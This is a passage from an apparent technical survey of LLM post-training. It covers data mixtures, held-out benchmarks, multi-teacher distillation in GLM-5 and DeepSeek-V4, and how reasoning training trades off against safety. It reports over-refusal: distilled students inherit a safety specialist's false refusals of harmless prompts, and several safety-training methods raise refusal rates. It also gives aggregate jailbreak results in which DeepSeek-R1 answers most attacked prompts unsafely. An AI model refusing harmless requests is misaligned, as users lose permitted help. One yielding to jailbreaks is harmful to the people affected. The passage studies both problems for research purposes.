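Here $L$ is the average loss on the response, with and without the question. A high ratio means the question does little to help predict the response. Training on the mathematics examples with the highest ratios raised the AIME 2024 score by 3.8 points over Alibaba's model, and training on those with the lowest raised it by 1.7. For code, the examples with the highest ratios lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 6.0 points, and those with the lowest raised it by 0.9. Mathematics therefore benefited more from high ratios and code from low ones. The team suspects that an 8B model lacks the capacity to accommodate both, and leaves open whether larger models have the same conflict.

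ZTE's best mixture had 44,000 mathematics examples, 17,000 code examples and 89,000 others. The model trained on it averaged 61.0 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for Alibaba's model, but scored only 77.1 on IFEval, compared with 82.6 for Alibaba's. Adding instruction-following examples brought the IFEval score back up to 82.3.

Cleaning the data helped too. In a separate run, ZTE removed the 7.1% of examples that had failed a correctness check, and the IFEval score rose from 81.2 to 83.4 without any dedicated instruction data. A team that finds weak instruction-following after SFT can therefore try better data before adding or moving a stage.

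Averages can hide much larger differences. A model trained on one selection of mostly long mathematics examples scored 11.4 points higher than Alibaba's model on the reasoning part of LiveBench but 34.8 points lower on the language part.

### Development tests and unseen tests

ZTE chose its final mixture because it had the highest average, then reported that same average as the result. This tends to overstate how good the chosen mixture is. If a team compares 20 equally good mixtures, and each average has an independent standard error of one point, the highest-scoring one will appear about 1.9 points better than it is. ZTE's six-point lead is probably too large for this effect to explain, but the effect could explain small differences between mixtures.

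A regression suite has the same weakness. If a team adjusts its pipeline until no tracked benchmark falls, it may have moved the losses to abilities it doesn't track.

The usual remedy in machine learning is to hold some tests back. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) did this for a whole post-training pipeline, using development benchmarks to choose data, methods and settings, and keeping unseen benchmarks for the final evaluation.

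| Skill | Development tests | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction-following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

Pairing the tests by skill makes the results easy to interpret. If a change raises IFEval but not IFEval-OOD, which uses different constraints, the model has probably learned IFEval's constraints rather than a general skill. Once the team changes the pipeline in response to the unseen tests, they no longer count as unseen. Safety had no unseen test, so this check couldn't detect whether the team had tuned the pipeline too closely to its six safety tests.

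Amazon only partly used such a check. It tuned reasoning RL to GPQA, kept the coding checkpoint with the highest LiveCodeBench score, and tracked IFBench during instruction training, then reported all three benchmarks for the finished model. It also removed 4,187 SFT examples when screening for overlap with benchmark questions, which guards against memorised answers but not against choosing a pipeline by its test scores. The search benchmarks came closer to an unseen test, because Amazon ran them with a search engine the model had never used in training.

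## GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4: distillation as the last stage

Nemotron-Cascade 2 runs its repair step in the middle of the pipeline, but other developers in 2026 put on-policy distillation at the end. GLM-5 trains one model through a sequence of stages, then uses its earlier checkpoints as teachers to recover what the model has lost. DeepSeek-V4 trains separate specialists in parallel, then uses distillation to merge them into one model.

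### GLM-5: learning from its own checkpoints

The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe the first design in *GLM-5* (February 2026). The model has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token. After SFT, it went through three RL stages. Reasoning RL mixed mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools, in roughly equal parts. Agentic RL covered software engineering, command-line tasks and web research. General RL covered writing, conversation, translation and role-play. It used rules and reward models, with human-written answers as examples of style.

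The developers dropped the KL penalty from reasoning RL to speed up learning. They also expected that training for one objective after another would gradually weaken earlier abilities, and they rely on the final stage to restore them.

In that stage, the teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages. The prompts come from the teachers' RL training sets, in proportions the developers don't give. The training signal is the same token-by-token comparison with the teacher that Nvidia used.

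During distillation, a teacher scores every token, so GRPO doesn't need a group of answers to compare. GLM-5's developers therefore set the group size to 1 and the batch size to 1,024. Both were 32 in reasoning RL. If batch size counts prompts, an update in either stage covers 1,024 answers, but they come from 1,024 prompts in distillation instead of 32.

The student presumably starts from the general RL checkpoint, so it would begin as an exact copy of the teacher used for general RL prompts. Training on those prompts can then only keep the model close to where it started while the other teachers change it. The student would still get a small training signal at the start, because the software that generates answers computes the teacher's probabilities, and the training software computes slightly different ones for the same model.

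The developers say the stage recovers skills from SFT, reasoning RL and general RL, but they don't mention agentic RL. If no teacher covered agent tasks, the stage could have weakened the model's performance on them, as the search repair in the *ACLArena* experiment weakened customer service. *GLM-5* describes distillation as running throughout the RL sequence in its introduction, but only at the end in its detailed account. That account gives no scores from before or after the stage, so it doesn't show how much the model had lost or recovered.

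### DeepSeek-V4: merging specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek kept most of the pipeline from V3.2 but replaced the entire mixed RL stage with distillation.

Each specialist goes through SFT on data from its own domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction-following, and then through RL with rewards designed for that domain. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties. The finished model can answer directly, think, or think at great length. Qwen3 needed an SFT stage after reasoning RL to add its quick answers, which made it somewhat worse at mathematics.

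Because the specialists are trained in parallel, a regression in one doesn't carry over to the others. As with Llama 3's code specialist, regressions outside a specialist's own domain needn't reach the final model.

More than ten specialists teach the final model, which minimises a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences on its own answers:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q_i\big)$$

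Here $q_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, which typically reflects how important the specialist is.

Taken literally, the formula has every specialist score every answer. With weights that add up to 1, the best the student could do at each token would be a weighted geometric mean of its teachers:

$$\pi_\theta(v) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{N} q_i(v)^{w_i}$$

Suppose two tokens are possible in a mathematics answer. The mathematics specialist gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while a writing specialist gives each 0.5. With equal weights, the student would learn probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which dilutes the mathematics specialist's expertise. DeepSeek says that the student learns from whichever specialist is relevant to the task, and its software sorts training examples by teacher. So each prompt probably goes to one specialist, and the weights control how much each domain counts.

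DeepSeek says this approach largely avoids the losses that often come with mixed RL or merging parameters. Its main benchmark tables don't include the specialists, so they don't show how close V4 comes to each one. Qiu points out that neither the DeepSeek-V4 report nor the GLM-5 report compares the parallel and sequential designs under the same training budget.

### Why DeepSeek compares whole vocabularies

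In GLM-5, the training signal at each position covers only the token the student sampled. DeepSeek instead compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because the sampled-token signal is noisy and, DeepSeek reports, often makes training unstable.

The train question from earlier shows the difference. The student has written "2 hours", and the minutes come next. The table below gives its probabilities for the next token and those of a teacher that gets the correct answer, 25. The last two columns show how much one update changes the score from which each token's probability is computed, before scaling by the learning rate.

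| Next token | Student | Teacher | Update if the student writes "35" | Update from the whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −1.15 | −0.15 |
| 45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | +1.04 | −0.09 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.12 | +0.24 |

As before, writing "35" mostly promotes "45". The whole-vocabulary update lowers both wrong tokens and raises the right one, even though the student never wrote it. It changes the score of token $v$ by

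$$\pi_\theta(v)\left[D + \log\frac{q(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}\right]$$

where $D$ is the divergence between student and teacher, about 2.0 here. Averaged over many samples, the two methods give the same update. But this student writes "25" only once in twenty attempts, so a small number of samples can point in the wrong direction.

DeepSeek's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing the teacher's probability for each one at every position would take far too much memory. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer, which is much smaller, and recalculates the probabilities from it during training. It also loads each teacher from central storage only when needed.

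### From MiMo-V2-Flash to Solar Open 2 and Motif 3

Distilling several domain teachers into one student appeared in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, before either GLM-5 or DeepSeek-V4. According to Qiu, Xiaomi included the student itself among the teachers. This gives domains without a specialist a teacher that discourages the model from changing.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage, a South Korean company, used twelve specialist models as teachers for a model with 250 billion parameters. Three cover reasoning, five cover agents and tools, and four cover instruction-following, human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer when the model doesn't know). Each prompt goes to one teacher, and the student learns to match that teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Upstage avoids the memory problem the same way DeepSeek does, by storing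 a layer with 4,096 numbers per token instead of the 196,608 needed for the whole vocabulary.

Upstage left out any reward for correct answers. It argues that such a reward would be largely redundant, since the specialist teachers had already trained on checkable rewards. The reward would also require several answers per prompt and could give the student something to exploit. Without it, the student has little chance of surpassing its teachers, which Upstage accepts because it only wants the student to match them.

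*Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model that Motif Technologies trained using seven teachers. The company trained six of the teachers with RL and the seventh, for software engineering, with SFT on successful repairs. All seven derive from the same general SFT model that the student starts from. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that teachers this closely related to the student should work well.

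| Model | Teachers | What the student compares | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Checkpoints from its own earlier stages | The token it wrote | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | The whole vocabulary | Not given |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | The whole vocabulary | 1 |
| Motif 3 | Seven specialists | The token it wrote | 1 |

Motif's software can compare whole vocabularies, but the company chose not to use that feature. DeepSeek's warning about instability therefore doesn't seem to hold for every system. GLM-5 and Motif 3 both ignore tokens for which the generating and training software give results that differ too much, which may remove some of the worst noise. None of these developers publishes a full-scale comparison of the two signals.

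Upstage and Motif Technologies don't give benchmark scores for their specialists either, so readers can't tell which skills transferred well. The best evidence on this comes from experiments on smaller models.

### Replay during training or recovery at the end

Qiu's November 2026 study tests both designs on a 1.5-billion-parameter student, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Five public models trained from that student serve as specialists in logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction-following.

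In the baseline, the student learned from the five specialists one after another. In a version with replay, from the second stage on, the student took one step on prompts from an earlier domain after every three steps on the new domain. The teacher for that step was a frozen copy of the student from the end of the previous stage. Replay therefore requires keeping only one old model, whereas a recovery stage like GLM-5's needs a checkpoint from every stage.

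The table compares these with a recovery stage after the sequence and with a DeepSeek-style run that trained on all five domains together. The scores are averages over the tests in each domain.

| Domain, in training order | Starting model | Domain's specialist | Sequence alone | With replay | With final recovery | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 33.7 | 51.5 | 42.7 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
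| Mathematics | 26.2 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 38.2 |
| Code | 52.8 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 38.9 | 62.7 | 39.3 | 48.7 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Instruction-following | 22.7 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 35.7 | – | 42.9 | 46.7 | 48.6 | 49.0 |

Replay raised the average score by 3.80 points and the safety score by 9.36. Without replay, the student's final safety score was barely above its starting score, even though safety was the second-to-last domain it learned. Replay did not lower the score on the newest domain.

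This form of replay divides seven steps per stage among all the earlier domains, so each gets fewer as stages are added. Over the whole run, logic got 16 replay steps and safety got one. Giving every earlier domain seven steps in every stage raised the average to 48.9, matching recovery, but lowered instruction-following by 1.2 points. It also scales badly, since a fifteenth stage would need 98 replay steps alongside 21 on the new domain.

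The last two columns of the table are the closest to a direct comparison of GLM-5's design with DeepSeek's. Their averages differ by about 0.4 points, which is within the noise. The run on all domains together used more steps (208 versus 139). So in this experiment it mattered little whether the student learned the domains in sequence and then recovered what it had lost, or learned them all at once.

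The logic specialist alone averaged 48.9, as much as the best distilled students, because Nvidia had also trained it on mathematics, code and instruction-following. A method called TIES scored higher, at 52.3, by merging the specialists' parameters without any training, keeping only each specialist's largest changes from the starting model. The test favoured TIES because all five specialists had changed very little from the same starting model, and Ma and colleagues found that distillation beat merging in a 30-billion-parameter model. For a team with closely related specialists, merging is still worth trying first, since it takes almost no computing time.

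### Safety gains that came from refusing more

The safety average in Qiu's study combines two tests that reward refusing harmful requests with one that rewards answering harmless ones, so a model can raise its average by refusing almost everything.

That is largely what happened with recovery and with the heavier replay. Students trained either way responded safely to at least 90% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, but they answered only 16% to 27% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which merely look dangerous. The starting model answered 89% of these, and the student trained in sequence without replay answered 95%. Students trained with the lighter replay still answered 71% to 83%.

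The cause was probably the safety specialist, which itself answered only 25% of the harmless prompts. Distillation trains the student to agree with the teacher, so more effective distillation also copies more of the teacher's false refusals. When Qiu weighted refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones equally, the ranking reversed, with 14-test averages of 48.5 for light replay, 47.5 for heavy replay and 46.9 for recovery.

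Developers that use a safety specialist should therefore measure its false refusals before distilling from it. Motif Technologies trained its chat teacher, which covers safety, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and this should help reduce false refusals. But neither Upstage nor Motif Technologies includes a false refusal rate among its main benchmarks.

### Uneven transfer between domains

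Some skills pass from teacher to student much more completely than others. In Qiu's run on all five domains together, the student achieved 99% of the specialist's improvement in instruction-following, 93% in code, 83% in mathematics, 71% in logic and 69% in safety, an average of 83%.

One likely reason is that long answers can give a domain more weight, as in Rufus-Air's SFT mixture. Another is that the domains compete, since all the teachers change the same parameters.

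Qiu cites several attempts to deal with this. Open-MOPD divides the training tokens more evenly among domains, and other methods adjust the mix of domains as training proceeds. Some work on continual learning replays an old skill more as the model forgets it. This takes less training than replaying every skill equally, but it requires a test for each skill that might decline.

Another method, PMOPD, teaches domains in blocks and removes from each update the part that would disturb what earlier blocks taught. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8 this way, compared with 64.4 when every batch mixed the domains. Teaching domains in sequence therefore isn't inherently worse than mixing them, if something protects the earlier skills. However, the 65.8 came from the best of several orderings, so the comparison favors PMOPD.

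### Skills outside the distillation data

A student can match its teachers on the domains used for distillation and still get worse elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They used RL to train three specialists from it, each on a different set of mathematics problems, then distilled the specialists into the original model, singly and in combination. They also used the larger, stronger Qwen3-32B as a teacher.

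Students each taught by a single specialist reached 97% of their teachers' scores on GSM8K and MATH500. The next table shows the results on three harder competition tests.

| Training | Average change from Qwen3-8B on harder tests (points) |
|---|---|
| RL on one problem set (the specialists) | −11.4 |
| Distillation from one specialist | −8.6 |
| RL on several problem sets mixed | −15.7 |
| Distillation from several specialists | −11.2 |
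| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 |

Distillation degraded the model less than RL did in both comparisons, but every method left it worse than before. Much of the loss came from the specialists, which had also declined. The smaller loss with Qwen3-32B can't have been inherited from the teacher, because Qwen3-32B is generally better than Qwen3-8B on the harder tests.

The size of the specialists' losses should be interpreted with some caution, because Wang and colleagues classed a benchmark as familiar only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original score on it. The harder tests are therefore those on which at least one specialist lost 3% or more of that score. This division does match the difficulty of the tests, but it makes an average loss on the harder ones more likely from the outset.

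They also tested whether a student could use two skills together after learning them from different teachers. A student taught coding and long-document reading improved on separate tests of each. On questions about long code, which need both skills, it stayed at 44.0%, while its teachers scored 50.0% and 58.0%. Across three such pairs of skills, the students improved by 9% on the separate skills but scored 24% below the best teacher on combined tasks. Mixed RL did slightly worse, at 26% below.

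Broader training data largely removed the first problem. The student beat the original model on all five tests when 10% of the prompts came from a more varied mathematics collection and Qwen3-32B was the teacher. For AIME, however, the researchers counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right, which is more lenient than the average they used elsewhere.

Replay also helped. Mixing coding prompts into mathematics distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for those prompts, improved scores on five of eight tests outside the training data and lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.2 points. The AIME 2025 score rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, above the original model's. With eight answers to each of 30 questions, the standard error of that difference is up to 4.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

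### Whether small models are a guide to frontier ones

These experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4 is 200 times larger than Qwen3-8B. The difference in training data may matter more than the difference in size. Wang and colleagues distilled on one to three sets of mathematics problems, whereas DeepSeek and Upstage used ten or more teachers from many domains. A modest amount of varied data reversed the losses on harder tests, so those losses are probably smaller in a frontier pipeline.

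Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller version of their test on Qwen3-235B-A22B and report that the limitation did not look minor there either, though they give no figures. More varied prompts may also do little for combined skills, unless some of them require several skills at once.

Rankings of methods are less likely to carry over. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on a tiny model trained on arithmetic, distillation learned combinations of operations faster than mixed RL but levelled off at about 80% to 90% accuracy, and mixed RL eventually overtook it. In their Qwen3 experiments, however, distillation led on average. Qiu tested only one model size and one order of domains, so the tie between recovery and training on everything together could also disappear at a larger scale.

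The finding that students copy their teacher's false refusals is the one most likely to apply to large models, because it follows from the training objective. A larger student may be better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones, as Llama 3's larger models were, but distillation still rewards it for refusing whenever its teacher would.

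## What reasoning training does to harmlessness

Neither DeepSeek-R1's stage table nor Qwen3's includes a harmlessness test. If reasoning RL made either model more willing to help with a crime, its table wouldn't show the loss or which later stage repaired it. DeepSeek used its safety reward model only in R1's last 400 steps, and without a harmlessness test, readers can't tell whether those steps restored harmlessness or taught it for the first time. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, shows that such a table is feasible by scoring checkpoints from different training stages for harmful answers, false refusals and general ability.

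### R1's own safety results

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes tests of the finished model on six public benchmarks and an in-house set of 1,120 sensitive questions, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o classified each answer to the in-house questions as unsafe, safe (a relevant answer that points out the risks) or rejected (a bare refusal). DeepSeek then repeated the test with added instructions designed to get around a model's safety training.

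| Model | Unsafe | Rejected | Unsafe under attack | Rejected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

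DeepSeek concludes that R1's inherent safety is "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, but under attack R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. This comparison slightly disadvantages R1, because DeepSeek's results for other companies' models include the effect of their external filters. V3 without a filter is a fairer comparison, and its rate of unsafe answers under attack was still less than half of R1's.

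The external filter on DeepSeek's own service compares each user message with a list of sensitive terms. When it finds a match, V3 reviews the exchange against written safety rules, and the service can withdraw the answer. On plain questions, the filter cut unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but raised rejections by 21.7, so the share of safe, informative answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. Downloaded copies of R1 don't include the filter, and DeepSeek recommends that people who run them build a similar one.

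On the six public benchmarks, R1 averaged 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without it. The whole gap comes from HarmBench, the only benchmark for which DeepSeek gives separate scores (89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without). DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness there to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the unfiltered average probably makes R1 look more dangerous than it is.

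V3 and R1 share a base model, so comparing them is the closest thing to a test of what R1's training did to safety. R1's unsafe rate was 7.6 points higher than V3's, too large a gap to be chance with this many questions. The two were about equal on discrimination, but on illegal behaviour R1's rate was 28.9%, compared with 17.3% for V3. R1's rate on illegal behaviour was the highest in the comparison without the filter, so DeepSeek's statement that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well is true only with the filter. The two models' post-training also differed in many other ways, so reasoning training isn't the only possible cause.

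### The safety tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of reasoning training from those of safety training. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct on problems with long chains of thought. Huang and colleagues did only the safety training themselves, using SFT on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs.

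The experiments used two kinds of safety data. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question gets the same short thought and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it answers. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 test prompts for which a separate moderation model judges the answer harmful.

| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
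| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The first step raised the harmful score by 43.7 percentage points, to 3.6 times its earlier value. Huang and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a 43.7% increase. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the reasoning score by 30.9 points, more than the first step had raised it. SafeChain lowered it by only 7.1 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. For each point taken off the harmful score, the reasoning score fell by 0.52 points with DirectRefusal and 0.24 with SafeChain.

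The content of the examples probably explains most of this difference. DirectRefusal trains the model to think briefly and stop, and the mix contained no mathematics to counteract that. SafeChain at least keeps the model reasoning at length.

SafeChain can weaken a model's reasoning without making it safer, however. Training LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8.1 points, while its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model lost only 1.0 point on GPQA, and its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that training on familiar text does less damage to reasoning.

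The results for the first step should be read with care. Huang and colleagues use Qwen-32B-Instruct as the baseline for all three reasoning models, but according to DeepSeek's own paper, its distilled model started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. That model's score of 50.7 therefore isn't a rise from the Instruct model's 16.7. The definition of harm is also broad. One of their examples of a harmful answer is a translation of a swear word into Spanish.

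### Whether reasoning training always costs safety

*Safety Tax* used SFT for its reasoning step, and RL seems to do less damage. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after reasoning training. SFT raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 24.8 percentage points, while RL lowered it by 3.2.

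The average for RL makes it look slightly safer than it is, because some of the runs started from a mathematics model with almost no safety training, which already gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest set. In the three runs that started from an instruction-tuned assistant, the rate of harmful answers on that set rose by 0.6, 2.8 and 5.8 percentage points. These increases are still far smaller than the one for s1.1-32B, whose rate rose from 9.9% to 50.3%.

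Cho and colleagues also prove that RL leaves safety unchanged if a response's correctness is independent of its safety. They derive the best response distribution for each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change its response to a harmful request that never appeared in training.

SFT on reasoning data doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several assistants on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B version. But two 14B runs and small models from Google and Mistral didn't show the same pattern of losing safety while keeping their reasoning ability.

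In the models that became less safe, a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy from the models' internal activations. The models still encoded the distinction but no longer acted on it. To fix this, Zhu and colleagues find the direction in activation space that separates refusing from complying, and penalise movement along it during reasoning training. They report that this restored safety in both models without lowering benchmark reasoning scores.

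Some of the added risk appears when a model thinks before answering, without any change in its parameters. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four small Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers in all four, by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points, though the result for the 8B model could be due to chance. A developer that offers both modes therefore needs to test the safety of both.

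### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the conjecture that unfamiliar text causes the tax. They had the target model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words before training it on them. They kept the original if the rewrite was longer than 5,000 tokens or if the model commented on the task instead of doing it. This resembles Qwen's use of its own model's solutions in thinking mode fusion, but here the model paraphrases text from another source.

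s1.1-7B was trained on three safety datasets, with and without rewriting. The safety column shows the average share of safe responses across three tests of harmful requests, some of which are disguised.

| Safety data | Version | Reasoning average | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | Original | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal | Rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
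| STAR-1 | Original | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | Rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | Original | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT | Rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the reasoning performance lost with DirectRefusal but only a fifth of that lost with STAR-1. In a 32B model, DirectRefusal lowered the average reasoning score from 68.4 to 47.0, while the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1.

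The rewritten text was closer to the model's usual output and no longer repeated one fixed thought. Either change could explain the gain on DirectRefusal. The evaluation also cut off every answer at 5,000 tokens, which disadvantages models that reason at length. This may be why s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of the ordinary assistant it was trained from.

Xie and colleagues avoided the reasoning loss by training only a small set of added parameters (a method called QLoRA) on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples. Safety rose to 98.7 and the reasoning average to 59.2, slightly above the starting model's. This is the best evidence in their paper that safety training need not weaken reasoning.

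The results on false refusals are less encouraging. Xie and colleagues tested the models on the harmless requests in XSTest. The starting model answered all of them, while models trained on the original DirectRefusal or STAR-1 data answered only about half. The model trained on R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests with helpful answers, still answered 81%.

Training on just ten examples from any of the three datasets raised the safety average to at least 88, but the models then refused 48% to 70% of the harmless requests. Xie and colleagues don't report false refusals for the rewritten data, so it is unclear whether rewriting reduces them.

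### Rewards for safety and reasoning together

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RL instead of SFT for most of the safety training in *SAVeR²*. After a warm-up on 100 examples, they trained the model on harmful requests mixed with mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. Four rewards encouraged it to assess the risk in its reasoning, avoid harmful content throughout, give an answer consistent with that assessment, and offer useful advice when it refuses. GPT-4o graded the model's output against written guidance to produce these rewards, so they are not exact checks, although *SAVeR²* calls them verifiable.

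Their method also changes the update when safety and reasoning conflict. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients for the two objectives. If their inner product is negative, following $g_s$ would make reasoning worse, so training replaces it with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with reasoning gradient $g_r=(0,1)$ and safety gradient $g_s=(2,-1)$. Their inner product is −1, and the corrected safety gradient is $(2,0)$. Training keeps the part of the safety update that doesn't affect reasoning and drops the part that opposes it. This protection is only approximate for finite steps and covers only the kinds of reasoning problem in the training batch.

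The results below are for a 7B distilled version of R1. The first column averages two tests with harmful requests, the second averages five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge, and the third covers three sets of harmless requests.

| Safety training | Safe responses | General ability | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 65.5 | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | 59.3% | – | 2.0% |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 61.5 | 35.0% |
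| SAVeR² without harmless requests | 99.0% | 64.8 | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless requests | 96.1% | – | 22.3% |

Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. General ability fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the LiveCodeBench score fell by 6.0. Their main safety scores also match those of the version trained without harmless requests, which refused almost half of the harmless requests in the third column. Adding harmless requests to training more than halved the false refusals and lowered safety by only three points, but the false refusal rate was still almost five times the starting model's.

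The gradient correction itself seems to contribute little to reasoning. Without it, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench, and chance could explain much of these small differences. Mixing in reasoning problems probably contributed more.

Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter R1. On a benchmark that also examines the chain of thought, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0. MMLU fell by 1.3 points. The main results don't include mathematics or false refusals for this model, the two measures that would most clearly show what the model lost by becoming safer.

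### Restoring safety with thirty prompts

Latif and colleagues took a model that had already been through reasoning training, VibeThinker-3B, and tried to repair it with only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. At each step they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scored the copies' answers, and moved the model towards the changes that scored best. A second term pulls the parameters back towards their starting values $\theta_0$:

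$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\hat g_t - \alpha\lambda(\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the direction estimated from the copies, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. Latif and colleagues also instructed the model to assess each request for harm during training, but removed this instruction for the final test.

The unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the instruction-tuned model that VibeThinker came from. VibeThinker solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems after the training. Without the pull towards the starting values, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%. With GRPO, the unsafe rate barely changed and the model solved ten fewer problems, but that run used different prompts and a different number of samples, so it isn't a fair test of GRPO.

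This shows that a small repair is possible on one model, in one training run. The same language model graded the answers in training and in the final test, and earlier experiments had already used the test prompts. The reward discourages refusing harmless requests, but Latif and colleagues didn't test separately for false refusals, and they acknowledge that such a test is needed. Some of the improvement could therefore come from extra caution.

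### From small experiments to full pipelines

These experiments exaggerate some of the risks in a developer's pipeline, because few developers would teach reasoning with only worked problems and then teach safety with only refusals. Llama 3's SFT mixed safety data with general data, and R1's last RL stage combined safety rewards with reasoning problems without lowering the model's math scores.

Some post-training stages that these experiments leave out can also weaken safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on people's chat preferences reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points without any reasoning training.

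Better evidence comes from the released checkpoints of *Olmo 3* (2025), whose 7B base model the Allen Institute for AI trained into both an ordinary assistant (Instruct) and a reasoning model (Think). Latif and colleagues ran the missing safety tests on these checkpoints. The table gives the share of final answers judged unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
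|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
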